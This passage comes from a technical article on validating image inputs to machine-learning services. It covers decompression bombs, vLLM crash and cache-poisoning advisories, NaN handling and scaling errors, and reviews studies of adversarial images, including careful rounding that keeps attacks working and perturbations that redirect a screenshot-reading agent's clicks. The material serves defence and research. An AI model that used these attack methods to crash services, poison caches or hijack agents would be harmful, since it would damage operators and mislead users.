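A trial decode unpacks the whole image, so a decompression bomb, a small file built to unpack into an enormous one, can use up the server's memory during the check. PNG compression can shrink long runs of identical bytes by a factor of roughly 1,000. A plain black PNG of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels is therefore little more than a megabyte, smaller than the phone photograph in the plant example. Once decoded, it occupies 1.2 gigabytes, and converting the values to 32-bit floating-point numbers takes another 4.8 gigabytes. Ten such uploads at the same time would need 12 gigabytes for the decoded images alone.

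The usual protection is to read the declared width and height from the header and reject the file if the size is unacceptable, before reserving memory for the pixels. Xiao and colleagues reproduce an OpenCV patch that does this. It requires both dimensions to be greater than zero and limits the width, the height and the total number of pixels.

The patch calculates the total with 64-bit integers. An image of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels has 4,294,967,296 pixels, one more than the largest number an unsigned 32-bit integer can hold. In 32-bit arithmetic the product would wrap round to 0, which is below any maximum, so the image would pass the check. Integer overflows make up 4.55% of the sample that Lai and colleagues collected.

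The limit on total pixels also has to account for later resizing. Many image classifiers first scale the image proportionally so that its shorter side has a fixed length, such as 256 pixels, and then crop the centre. An image 10,000 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has only 30,000 values, but scaling its height to 256 makes it 2,560,000 pixels wide, or about 655 million pixels and nearly 2 gigabytes in total. A minimum of 32 pixels per side reduces the worst case for that width to about 20 million pixels. Alternatively, the service can limit the ratio of the longer side to the shorter one.

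A maximum of 25 million pixels would suit the plant service, since its typical photograph has about 12 million and the model uses only a small version of it. A hospital that analyses tissue slides with billions of pixels needs a different design, such as one that reads the image in tiles. In both cases, a memory limit on the decoding process is a useful second safeguard, because an attacker can put false values in the file's header.

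### Recent flaws in serving software

Shape errors still crash current systems. vLLM is an open-source engine that runs large language models, including multimodal models that accept images and text, for many users. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), an advisory in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a user could crash a vLLM server with a one-pixel image.

Software can store a colour image with the channels last (height by width by 3) or first (3 by height by width). The image processor in this case inferred the order from the shape. A one-pixel colour image stored with the channels last has the shape (1, 1, 3), which is ambiguous because 1 is a plausible channel count for a greyscale image and 3 for a colour one. The processor wrongly treated the first number as the channel count and calculated that the image would yield 17 patches, the pieces into which the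 model divides a picture, but the tensor contained 9. Trying to split 9 patches into 17 raised an unhandled error, and the engine shut down.

The flaw affected models with the Idefics3 design, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* confirms that it also affected the company's commercial AI Inference Server. A one-pixel PNG has a valid format and valid values, so it passes a trial decode, a range check and any maximum size limit. The advisory suggests setting a minimum image size and catching the error, so that the server rejects the one request and keeps running. If the channel order were stated, the software would not have to guess it.

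A shape check can also be incomplete. Some vLLM interfaces let a client send embeddings, the numerical representation that a model computes from an image, instead of the image. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), a client could crash the engine with embeddings that had the right number of dimensions but the wrong shape. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) attributes the crash to software that validated only the number of dimensions. If a model expects 576 rows of 4,096 numbers, for example, an array of 576 rows of 1,000 numbers passes this check because it also has two dimensions, and the failure comes later. The crash was possible even when the model was not meant to accept embeddings.

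A third flaw in vLLM could produce wrong answers. To save work, the engine keeps a cache of results for images it has already processed and looks them up by hash, a short code calculated from the data. OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) reports that vLLM calculated the hash from the pixel bytes alone. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 can contain the same bytes in the same order but look different, because the rows break in different places. Both would get the same hash, so the engine could return the result for one when a user sent the other. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes this as a way for an attacker to poison the cache.

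Both images in that example have permitted shapes, so a shape check would accept each of them. The fix is to include the dimensions in the hash. OSV recommends also including the colour mode and the palette, since two images with identical pixel bytes can have different colours if their palettes differ.

GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) covers files that decode without error but give the model a different image from the one a person sees. Phones often store a photograph sideways with an instruction to rotate it for display, and vLLM ignored that instruction. It also mishandled one form of PNG transparency, which could make faint overlays visible to the model, and loaded only the first frame of an animation. A service can avoid the rotation problem by rotating the image before checking its dimensions. Attackers can exploit a related mismatch with images whose meaning changes when software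 resizes them.

### Severity and actual attacks

| Flaw in vLLM | Affected versions | Severity score (version of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel image, CVE-2026-22773 | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 | 6.5 (3.1) |
| Wrongly shaped embeddings, CVE-2025-62372 | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 | 8.3 (4.0) |
| Hash without shape, CVE-2025-46722 | 0.7.0 to before 0.9.0 | 4.2 (3.1) |
| Rotation, transparency and frames, CVE-2026-12491 | 0.11.0 up to 0.23.0 | 4.8 (3.1) |

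The scores run from 0 to 10 and describe how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. They do not measure how often anyone has used it. The first two flaws let a user with ordinary access crash the engine over the network. Much of the difference between their scores, 6.5 and 8.3, probably comes from the use of two different versions of the scale. Upgrading to version 0.12.0 fixed the first three flaws but not the fourth.

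Some records include a field on exploitation. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" for the one-pixel image flaw two days after publication. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) has the same entry for the embeddings flaw, dated four days after NVD published it. These early entries cannot rule out later attacks, and a company whose server crashes may never learn why or report it. The records also omit how many servers ran the affected versions, so nobody can calculate a rate of attack from them.

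Flaws that change a model's answer may be missing from the CVE catalogue. Stevens and colleagues received CVE identifiers for three flaws that allowed an attacker to run code or stop a service. The flaws they found that led only to wrong predictions or groupings received none, and developers marked many of them as not to be fixed. Adversarial examples are even less likely to appear in the catalogue, because they don't require a programming error.

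## Rules of arithmetic: checks for NaN, infinity and wrong scaling

An image can decode without errors and have the right shape but still reach the model as meaningless numbers, often because of a mistake in the service's own software. The service may keep returning labels instead of crashing. The rules of floating-point arithmetic determine which of these mistakes a check on pixel values can catch.

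### How NaN and infinity arise and spread

A floating-point calculation gives infinity when the result is too large for the number format, or when it divides a nonzero number by zero. It gives NaN when no answer makes sense, as with 0/0, infinity minus infinity, or zero times infinity.

An ordinary upload can produce NaN. Suppose the plant service improves contrast by replacing each value *v* with (*v* − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the image. If somebody uploads a photograph taken with the lens covered and every value is 0, each pixel becomes 0/0. Some scientific image files also contain NaN to mark missing measurements.

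Any sum or product that includes NaN is NaN, so even multiplying it by a weight of 0 gives NaN. In a convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters, one NaN pixel affects a 3 by 3 area after the first layer, 5 by 5 after the second and 7 by 7 after the third. Many classifiers then average over all positions, so a single NaN can turn every class score into NaN. In a vision transformer, one attention layer can spread NaN from one patch to all the others, because it computes each patch's output from all the patches.

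Infinity usually turns into NaN after a layer or two. Several filters turn an infinite pixel into plus infinity. The next layer multiplies those results by positive and negative weights and adds them, so it subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN.

Activation functions can stop NaN or infinity from spreading through a network. ReLU replaces negative values, including minus infinity, with 0. In *ReLU turns nan into zeros*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, users report that ReLU also returned 0 for NaN in early versions of the framework but returns NaN in later ones. With the older behaviour, a damaged image could produce ordinary-looking scores, so a service should test the input as well as the scores.

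### Range checks that let NaN through

Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so two range checks that look equivalent can treat it differently. A check that rejects an image if any value is below 0 or above 1 misses NaN, while a check that accepts an image only if every value is at least 0 and at most 1 catches it. Both checks reject infinity, so the second also works as a finiteness check.

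Clipping does not remove NaN in the most common libraries. NumPy, the standard Python array library, documents its clip function as equivalent to taking the larger of the value and the lower bound, then the smaller of that result and the upper bound. NumPy's maximum function returns NaN if either element is NaN, so the NaN remains after clipping. PyTorch's *torch.maximum* also returns NaN in this case. The Data APIs standard for Python array libraries has explicitly required *clip* to do the same since version 2024.12.

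Not all software has followed the rule. PyTorch's *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly* corrected the framework's clipping function on Apple graphics hardware. PyTorch's *torch.fmax* deliberately returns the other element if exactly one of the two is NaN. Clipping built on that function turns NaN into 0, which later checks cannot distinguish from an ordinary black value.

| Operation | 0.5 | 300 | Infinity | NaN |
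|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if below 0 or above 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Accept only if at least 0 and at most 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Clip to 0 and 1, usual rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | NaN |
| Clip to 0 and 1, using fmax | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bounds can contain NaN too, for instance if a program calculates them from faulty data. In the PyTorch change *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels*, Gimelshein notes that clipping used to pass on NaN only from the input, and makes it pass on NaN from the bounds too.

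### How a server returns a label from NaN scores

A classifier usually produces one score per class. The argmax function finds the position of the highest score, and the server looks up that position in its list of labels. Argmax returns a position even if the scores include NaN. In an example from NumPy's documentation, the array contains NaN, 4, 2 and 3, and argmax returns 0, the position of the NaN.

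PyTorch's *torch.argmax* returns the first position when several values tie for the maximum. NaN is not equal even to itself, so the code needs a separate rule for it. In the copy of PyTorch 2.0.1 on the package host Gemfury, the source file *SharedReduceOps.h* ranks NaN above every number and picks the lower position between two NaNs. If all scores are NaN, the answer is position 0, which in the usual ImageNet list of labels is the tench, a freshwater fish. The plant service would name the first species in its list.

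A confidence threshold blocks answers based on NaN scores only if the developer writes it to release answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, rather than to withhold those below 0.5. The confidence calculated from NaN scores is also NaN, and both comparisons are false for NaN, so the first rule withholds the answer and the second releases it.

NumPy also offers nanargmax, which ignores NaNs and raises an error if every score is NaN. If only some scores are NaN, it returns the index of the highest remaining score, which hides the fault.

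The label can also depend on the software that runs the model. In *Relax ONNX ArgMax returns different index from ONNX Runtime*, a user named ALinrunrun compared TVM, a compiler for neural networks, with NumPy and ONNX Runtime. For the scores 2, NaN, 7, 4 and 1, TVM returned the position of the 7, while the other two returned the position of the NaN. When the NaN came last, all three returned its position. A NaN in the input usually spreads to every score, so a mix of NaN and ordinary scores more often indicates a fault in the model, such as a damaged weight.

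### Wrong scaling

Scaling mistakes produce finite numbers, and whether a range check catches them depends on where in the pipeline it runs. After normalisation with the usual ImageNet constants, valid values run from −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green, and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue.

A developer might save effort by checking all three channels against one shared range, −2.12 to 2.64. That check accepts a red value of 2.64, but reversing the normalisation gives 2.64 × 0.229 + 0.485 = 1.09, or 278 on the 0–255 scale. It also accepts a blue value of −2.12, which converts to −18.

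Separate ranges solve this but introduce a rounding problem. The lower bound for blue is −1.804, so a check that rounds it to −1.80 rejects every image that contains a fully black pixel. Checking before normalisation is simpler because the bounds are exactly 0 and 1 for all channels.

The next table follows the red values of a photograph that uses the full range from 0 to 255.

| Mistake | Red values that reach the model | Outside −2.12 to 2.25? |
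|---|---|---|
| None | −2.12 to 2.25 | no |
| No division by 255 | −2.12 to 1,111 | yes |
| Division by 255 twice | −2.12 to −2.10 | no |
| No normalisation | 0 to 1 | no |
| Normalisation twice | −11.37 to 7.70 | yes |

Dividing the pixel values twice makes the photograph almost uniformly black, but every value is still valid. A check on the largest value would flag the error, but it would also flag photographs taken at night, so the service should log such images and look for a sudden increase in their number.

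A missing division can also produce infinity. Many services run models in half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format whose largest finite number is 65,504. A first-layer filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three channels sums 147 products. If all the inputs are about 1,111 and all the weights are 0.5, the total is about 81,700, which half precision stores as infinity.

### Why clipping hides a mistake that rejection reveals

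Suppose a new release of the plant service leaves out the division by 255. If the service rejects values above 1, almost every request fails within minutes of the release, and the engineers can go back to the previous version.

If it clips those values to 1 instead, it keeps labelling photographs that are now almost white, and the clipped images pass later range checks. A log of the smallest and largest value in each image shows 0 and 1, as it would for a good photograph with strong contrast. The engineers find out only when users complain about wrong plant names, and by then the original values may be gone.

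Clipping can hide a mistake in its own settings. If a developer swaps the bounds, NumPy does not check their order and sets every element to the value given as the maximum. PyTorch documents the same behaviour. With the minimum set to 1 and the maximum to 0, every photograph becomes black and no error appears. A range check with swapped bounds would reject every image, so somebody would notice the mistake at once.

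Rejecting an input denies service to a user who may have done nothing wrong, so the service should clip the small overshoots from bicubic resizing rather than reject them. It should reject large excesses at this step, because resizing valid pixels cannot produce a value of 1,000.

### Errors that pass every range check

Some mistakes leave every pixel value valid. For example, if the software swaps the red and blue channels, a red poppy appears blue in the photograph.

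In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured how such mistakes affect accuracy. They ran well-known classifiers, including versions of MobileNet, on Pixel phones with ImageNet photographs and introduced one mistake at a time. A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1–3%, apparently meaning percentage points. Swapping channels lowered it by 7–19%, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21–39%, even though the training data for most of these models included altered images, such as rotated or flipped ones.

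They also supplied values from 0 to 1 to models that expect −1 to 1, which reduced accuracy by up to 20%. All those values lie inside the expected range. The wrong scaling has the same effect as washing out the photograph, but the model still recognises enough objects for the service to seem to work. None of these mismatches causes an error when the program runs.

Two programs can both offer "bilinear" resizing and produce different images. When the plant service shrinks a photograph from 3,024 pixels to 224 on the shorter side, each new pixel stands for about 182 old ones. OpenCV's bilinear method calculates the new pixel from only four of the old ones, whereas the Pillow library averages over a wider area, so fine patterns such as leaf veins can come out differently. Attackers can also exploit the pixels that OpenCV leaves out.

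*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of more than 20 models, trained ImageNet classifiers with one set of software and tested them with four image decoders and 11 resizing methods. ResNet-50, a widely used network, started at 76.39% accuracy. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by 0.98 percentage points on average, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. MCUNet, a very small network for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.31 points when only the resizing method changed. Larger models in the same family generally lost less, so these figures may overstate the problem for today's large models.

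Small losses from individual mismatches can add up. With all the benchmark's mismatches combined, including some inside the model, ResNet-50 lost 3.95 points and fell below the smaller ResNet-34 running without mismatches. With half precision, no classifier lost more than 0.05 points, so its limited range rarely matters when the scaling is right.

For object detection, Qiu and colleagues found that resizing changed mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, by only 0.1%, while *SysNoise* reports losses of up to 3.15 points. Much of the gap probably arises because *SysNoise* included cruder resizing methods such as nearest neighbour, which copies a single original pixel for each new one.

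Training with a mix of resizing methods can make a model less sensitive to resizing differences. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% with that method but 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest neighbour. When the researchers chose a resizing method at random during training, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six methods they tested. Adversarial training increased the accuracy lost to most kinds of mismatch, which suggests that resistance to adversarial examples and resistance to software differences are separate properties.

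A service that uses someone else's model can instead decode and resize images with the software used in training. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) notes that PyTorch's official example code decodes images with Pillow and resizes them with Pillow's bilinear method. This is a sensible first guess if the model's documentation doesn't specify the software.

To test the guess, the engineers store the array that the training software produces for each of a few reference photographs and compare it with the array from the deployed service. Qiu and colleagues automate this comparison. If the arrays differ, their example code swaps the red and blue channels and compares again. A match then shows that the channels were in the wrong order.

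Engineers should also compare the model's scores with those from a correct run. On phones, an 8-bit version of MobileNet v3 had 0% accuracy because of faults inside the network, which no check on the image could have found. Qiu and colleagues traced the faults to two types of layer by comparing each layer's output with that of a correct run.

### The complete sequence of checks

The following sequence suits the plant service. "Require" means that the service stops with an error if the condition is not true.

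```
Before each release:
 1  require reference photographs to give the stored arrays and scores

For each upload:
 2  require file size within limit and opening bytes of a JPEG
 3  require header width and height >= 32, and
            width * height <= 25,000,000
 4  decode to RGB in a separate process with a memory limit;
            stop on any error
    rotate as the file's orientation tag instructs
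 5  require 3 channels, expected data type, sides within limits
 6  require every value >= 0 and <= 255
    resize with the method used in training
 7  require no large excess, then clip to 0 and 255
    divide by 255
 8  require every value >= 0 and <= 1
    normalise each channel
 9  require every value to be finite
    run the model
10  require every score to be finite
    return the label with the highest score
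```

1. Swapped channels and wrong resizing affect every upload and leave valid values, so the engineers have to find them before users do. Differences beyond a small rounding tolerance stop the release.
2. These tests need almost no computation and keep unwanted formats away from the decoder.
3. Only a test before decoding stops a decompression bomb. Shrinking an oversized image would require decoding it first, so the service rejects it.
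4. The separate process contains decoder crashes, and any decoding error ends the request because a partly decoded image could still get a label.
5. The header may be false, so the service tests the actual array. It does this after the rotation, which can exchange width and height.
6. For 8-bit images this always passes. If the service also accepts floating-point arrays, the test has to come before resizing, which would spread NaN to neighbouring pixels, and before any conversion to integers, which can turn NaN into an ordinary number. The service rejects bad values because it cannot know what the client meant.
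7. This is the only place where the service clips, since small excesses here come from its own resizing. The bounds are 0 and 255, so clipping cannot hide a missing division in the next step.
8. After step 7, a value above 1 means that the service's own software is wrong. It should report a server error and alert the engineers.
9. Faulty constants, such as a spread of 0, can still produce infinity or NaN during normalisation. Clipping would turn infinity into a plausible value.
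10. Half precision can overflow inside the model even when the input is valid. The test has to come before argmax, which would return a label anyway.

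## Experiments with attackers who ignore the defence

Unlike clipping, rounding, compression and blur change valid pixel values, so they can disrupt a perturbation that stays within the allowed range. An oblivious attacker does not account for this disruption.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Gradient-based attacks usually produce fractional pixel values. An attack may raise a pixel from 120 to 120.3, but an ordinary 8-bit PNG stores only whole numbers, so rounding to the nearest level returns the pixel to 120 and removes that part of the perturbation. An attacker who has to upload an image file therefore faces this preprocessing step even if the service has no defence.

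While searching for a perturbation, Carlini and Wagner ignored the requirement that pixel values be whole levels, and they rounded the result afterwards. If rounding spoiled the attack, they changed one pixel value at a time, keeping to whole levels, until the attack worked again. This repair succeeded for all of their attacks. They note that rounding rarely matters when an attack moves every value by 10% of the range, or about 25 levels, but their own attacks made much smaller changes.

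In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) studied what happens without such a repair. They found that 88% of the 25 papers on adversarial examples they examined from two 2019 conferences produced arrays with fractional values instead of images. If an attack moves every pixel value by the same fraction of a level, rounding restores the original image when the fraction is below one half, and enlarges every change to a full level when it is between one half and one.

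In most attacks the changes differ from value to value. Bonnet and colleagues modelled such a perturbation as a random direction with a fixed Euclidean length. If *u* is the root mean square change per value, in levels, rounding raises the mean squared change from *u*² to about *u*² + 1/12 when *u* is large, and makes the perturbation smaller when *u* is below about 0.28. At 0.2, for example, only about 1.2% of the values have changed by more than half a level. Rounding puts those values one whole level from the original and returns all the others to it, so the mean squared change drops from 0.04 to 0.012.

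Bonnet and colleagues also devised a more careful way to round, in which each value can go either up or down to a whole number, so 120.3 can become 120 or 121.

1. Choose the neighbour closer to the original image for every value.
2. Compute the gradient once, to estimate how much each value would help the attack if it took the other neighbour.
3. Rank the values by how much they help relative to how much they enlarge the perturbation.
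4. Switch values in that order, using a binary search to find the smallest number of switches that makes the model err.

The search needs at most 18 runs of the network per image. Bonnet and colleagues tested four attacks on ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ordinary rounding ruined all four, while careful rounding kept success rates nearly the same as without rounding. Against the larger ResNet-50, a carefully rounded single-step attack succeeded on more than 90% of the images with a root mean square change of at most half a level.

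Large perturbations can fail after rounding too. In one attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the perturbation after ordinary rounding changed a photograph of a street sign by 7.16 levels (root mean square), but the model still recognised the sign. With careful rounding, a change of 6.91 levels was enough to make the model label it "doormat". The first attempt probably failed because the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, which left the image only just across the boundary between two labels, where a small rounding error can push it back. Rounding is less likely to undo an attack that goes a little further past the boundary.

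Bonnet and colleagues say that a service could block most published attacks by testing whether the input consists of whole-number pixel levels. A service that accepts floating-point arrays could multiply each value by 255 and reject the array if the results are not whole numbers, within a small tolerance. The test would also reject images that honest clients resize and send without rounding, and a carefully rounded adversarial example would pass it.

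### Valid images after storage

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, checked the format of adversarial images on a much larger scale. They attacked four vision-language models, which answer questions about an image, on three sets of questions. The attack leaves the answer unchanged but manipulates the confidence score, which a service might use to decide whether to trust the answer. The researchers used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and saved the results as 8-bit images. All 120,000 images lay within the budget and the valid range, so a range check would have accepted them.

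The researchers measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each combination of model and question set, the median rate over seven kinds of confidence score was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. It fell to 0.09 or less when the attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker without that knowledge, tested on two kinds of score, reduced the rate to between 0.26 and 0.46.

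Of the 120,000 saved images, 7,370 (6.1%) were identical to the originals. In 328 of these cases, the search found no usable perturbation and the researchers kept the original image. They attribute the other 7,042 to rounding, but this is hard to reconcile with their settings, because the attack changed values in steps of two whole levels and rounding cannot erase a change that large. In some of these cases the gradient may have been zero, so the attack never changed the image. The 6.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often 8-bit storage stops an attack. In the other 93.9% of images, the largest change to any value averaged between 7.6 and 7.9 levels, depending on the model and the question set.

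### Rounding to fewer levels

A service can round pixel values more coarsely than the file format does. Reducing the bit depth to 3 bits leaves 8 values per colour channel, about 36.4 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how this rounding affects changes of 8 on that scale.

| Original value | Attacked value | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding | Change that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
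| 109 | 117 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 0 |
| 124 | 132 | 109.3 | 145.7 | +36.4 |
| 150 | 142 | 145.7 | 145.7 | 0 |
| 165 | 157 | 182.1 | 145.7 | −36.4 |

Rounding erases the change from 109 to 117 because both values are closest to the same level. The change from 124 to 132 crosses the midpoint between two levels, at 127.5, so rounding turns it into a jump of about 36.

If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 levels crosses a midpoint in about 22% of cases, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 36.4 levels. The average change after rounding is therefore still about 8 levels (0.22 × 36.4). The attack would still shift the earlier linear classifier's score by about 4.7, because rounding puts the same total change into fewer pixel values.

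The effect of rounding is harder to predict with photographs and deep networks. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so rounding may erase the perturbation across one patch of sky and enlarge it across another. A deep network may also respond differently to a few large changes than to the many small ones for which the attacker computed the gradient. Only an experiment can show how much of the attack survives. Rounding also degrades the photograph itself, since 3 bits per channel leave only 512 possible colours.

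Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 4-bit rounding, which has levels 17 apart, against attacks that took no account of it. The rounding gave little protection, since an attacker could still move one of the confidence scores a median of 95.6% as far as without it, and in some cases slightly further. It also did harm by changing the model's own answer in 4% to 27% of cases.

### Six defences on three networks

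Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, report a better result for 4-bit rounding, but only on one network. They took 500 small photographs that three ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly, attacked them with a single step along the gradient's sign, and then applied six preprocessing defences modelled on earlier work by Guo and colleagues. The table shows the share of fooled images that returned to the correct label at the smallest attack budget.

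| Defence | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% |
| Blur, then JPEG compression | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
| Median filter (5 by 5 pixels) | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% |

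The attack fooled ResNet50 on 471 of the 500 images, and the 52.23% recovery rate corresponds to 246 of those. No defence recovered more than 0.6% on EfficientNetB0, and at larger budgets none recovered as much as 9% on MobileNetV2. Rounding takes 0.02 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 390 for the network, so its running time is no obstacle to using it.

Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to network design. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 filter each channel separately before combining the channels, which saves computation and makes them popular on phones and cameras. Three networks are too few to establish that design is the cause, and several of the reported figures point to a scaling fault instead.

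The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how similar two images are. Above 40 decibels, the difference is hard to see. For EfficientNetB0, the PSNR was 4.56 decibels for every budget and defence. That corresponds to a root mean square difference of about 151 levels, roughly the difference between a photograph and a white rectangle. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and leave the figure out of their comparisons of image quality. But scaling inside a network should not affect a comparison between two images outside it. If the software gave EfficientNetB0 wrongly scaled images, that mistake would have caused the near-zero recovery.

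The PSNR for the other two networks raises further doubts about scaling. The smallest budget is 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.13 of a level, which rounding to 8 bits would erase. But the reported PSNR of 51.16 decibels implies a difference of about 0.7 of a level. Software that drops fractions instead of rounding would produce this difference, because 120.13 becomes 120 but 119.87 becomes 119, so half the values fall by a full level. At the two largest budgets, the PSNR implies that the perturbations for ResNet50 were about twice as large as those for MobileNetV2, so the networks were not compared at equal perturbation sizes.

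The success rates are also odd, because an attack normally works less well on a network it was not built for. Perturbations computed for MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet50 every time, whereas those computed for ResNet50 itself fooled it in 94.2% of cases at the smallest budget. Wrongly scaled images could explain the pattern, because a network can misclassify them whatever the perturbation. This does not prove a fault, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the scaling checked to test the claim about network design.

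### A detection rule that points the wrong way

Mukta and colleagues suggest using the failed defences to detect attacks. The service would run the model on the raw image and on a preprocessed copy, and reject the image if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. The rule comes from feature squeezing, an earlier detection method.

In tests by Mukta and colleagues on EfficientNetB0, preprocessing lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points, while adversarial images almost never returned to the correct label. They report that preprocessing disrupts clean predictions and leaves adversarial ones largely unchanged. A service that rejects images whose outputs change after preprocessing would then reject clean photographs and accept adversarial ones. If anything, the results support rejecting images whose outputs do not change.

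Reversing the rule, so that the service rejects every image whose label stays the same after filtering, does not work either. With the 5 by 5 median filter, which had the largest effect, 55.2% of clean images kept their correct label, so the service would reject more than half of its honest users' photographs.

The recovery rate is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because an adversarial image can change from one wrong label to another, which alters the output a great deal without counting as a recovery. Mukta and colleagues' rule uses the difference between outputs, but they did not report that difference or how many attacks and clean images the rule would flag. They acknowledge that the rule still needs to be tested, including against an attacker who tries to keep the difference small.

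### Compression and blur

Compression and blur did much better in the tests in *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026). Ran and Zhao attacked two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the position where a program should click. An attacker could move a click from a quantity field to the checkout button, for example. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the attack did not take preprocessing into account.

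| Preprocessing | Model | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Click misses the right element | Click hits the attacker's element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | OS-Atlas | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | OS-Atlas | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| Gaussian blur | OS-Atlas | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| None | UGround | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | UGround | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
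| Gaussian blur | UGround | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

The last two columns cover only tasks the model got right on the unaltered screenshot. Some of the remaining misses probably come from the preprocessing. Compression alone reduced the number of tasks OS-Atlas got right by a net 63, or 5.9% of the original 1,071. By comparison, its miss rate under attack was 19.61%.

Blur weakens a perturbation by averaging neighbouring pixels. If an attack alternately raises and lowers columns of pixels by 16 levels, the 3-by-3-pixel blur that Ran and Zhao used reduces these stripes to about 1.5 levels. JPEG has a similar effect because it describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and usually rounds the fine ones more heavily. But if the attack raises a large patch by 16 levels, the middle of the patch is still 16 levels brighter after the blur. The protection therefore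 depends on the perturbation consisting mainly of fine patterns, and an attacker can stay within the budget without using them.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues obtained weaker protection from JPEG, even at quality 50, which compresses more heavily. An attacker who ignored the compression could still move the confidence score 38% to 76% as far as without it. The compression also changed 3% to 36% of the model's own answers. The two studies measured different outcomes, which probably explains part of the gap. A click either hits an element or misses it, so a perturbation that loses half its strength may fail completely, whereas a confidence score can still move by half as much.

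Ran and Zhao state that their results with compression and blur apply only to attacks that ignore the preprocessing and do not establish robustness against an adaptive attack.

### What an oblivious test can show

If a correctly run attack succeeds while ignoring a defence, that rules the defence out, because an attacker who knows about the defence can use the same attack. Mukta and colleagues argue more broadly that a defence that fails against their simple single-step attack will fail against every stronger one. This is true for adaptive attackers, who can always fall back on the simple attack, but not for every more sophisticated attack that ignores the defence. In experiments by Bonnet and colleagues, ordinary rounding ruined the small perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's method produced.

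A good result in an oblivious test is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the image. In one case, the probability that a correct answer received the higher confidence score was 0.808 without an attack, 0.784 under an oblivious attack, and 0.200 under an attack that took the noise into account.

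The same tests also measure how preprocessing affects accuracy on clean images, and that result holds whatever the attacker knows. If compression lowers a plant service's accuracy on clean images by five percentage points, the service is less accurate even when nobody is attacking it.

Some real attackers are oblivious to the defence. They may reuse images built for another model or made before the service added a compression step, or they may not know that a website recompresses every upload. Such attackers often lack the model's weights too, which can weaken them more than the preprocessing does. When Ran and Zhao tried images built for one of their models on the other, the model's click missed the right element in 17.0% or 38.6% of cases, depending on the direction, and hit the attacker's chosen element in only 3.4% or 8.7%.

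An attacker with the weights may well know about the defence. Anyone who downloads an open model usually gets its preprocessing code too, and standard steps such as JPEG compression are easy to guess. An attacker who doesn't know which steps the service uses can still prepare many images and upload them in turn. If each image has a 20% chance of still working after preprocessing, and the chances are independent, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five uploads succeeds. At 4.55%, the success rate for a chosen click on OS-Atlas after compression, 50 uploads give about a 90% chance. The true figures are probably lower, because attempts on the same screenshot will often fail for the same reason. Even so, a service that allows unlimited uploads should not treat a low success rate per image as protection.

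## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows that a service rounds or compresses its images can try to build a perturbation that survives this preprocessing. Ordinary PGD does this poorly because it gets no usable gradient through a rounding step. Researchers often mistook PGD's failures for robustness until others fixed the attack.

### Why a stalled attack is no evidence of robustness

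On a graph, rounding looks like a staircase. On each flat stretch, a small change to the input does not change the output, so the derivative is zero. At the edge of a stair, the output jumps and has no derivative. PGD calculates its gradient with the chain rule, which multiplies the network's gradient by the derivative of every preprocessing step. If one of those derivatives is zero, the product is zero too, and PGD leaves its starting image unchanged.

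Suppose that a service rounds two pixel values to 0 or 1, with the midpoint at 0.5, and chooses between two labels by the sign of

*s* = 2*g*(*x₁*) − *g*(*x₂*),

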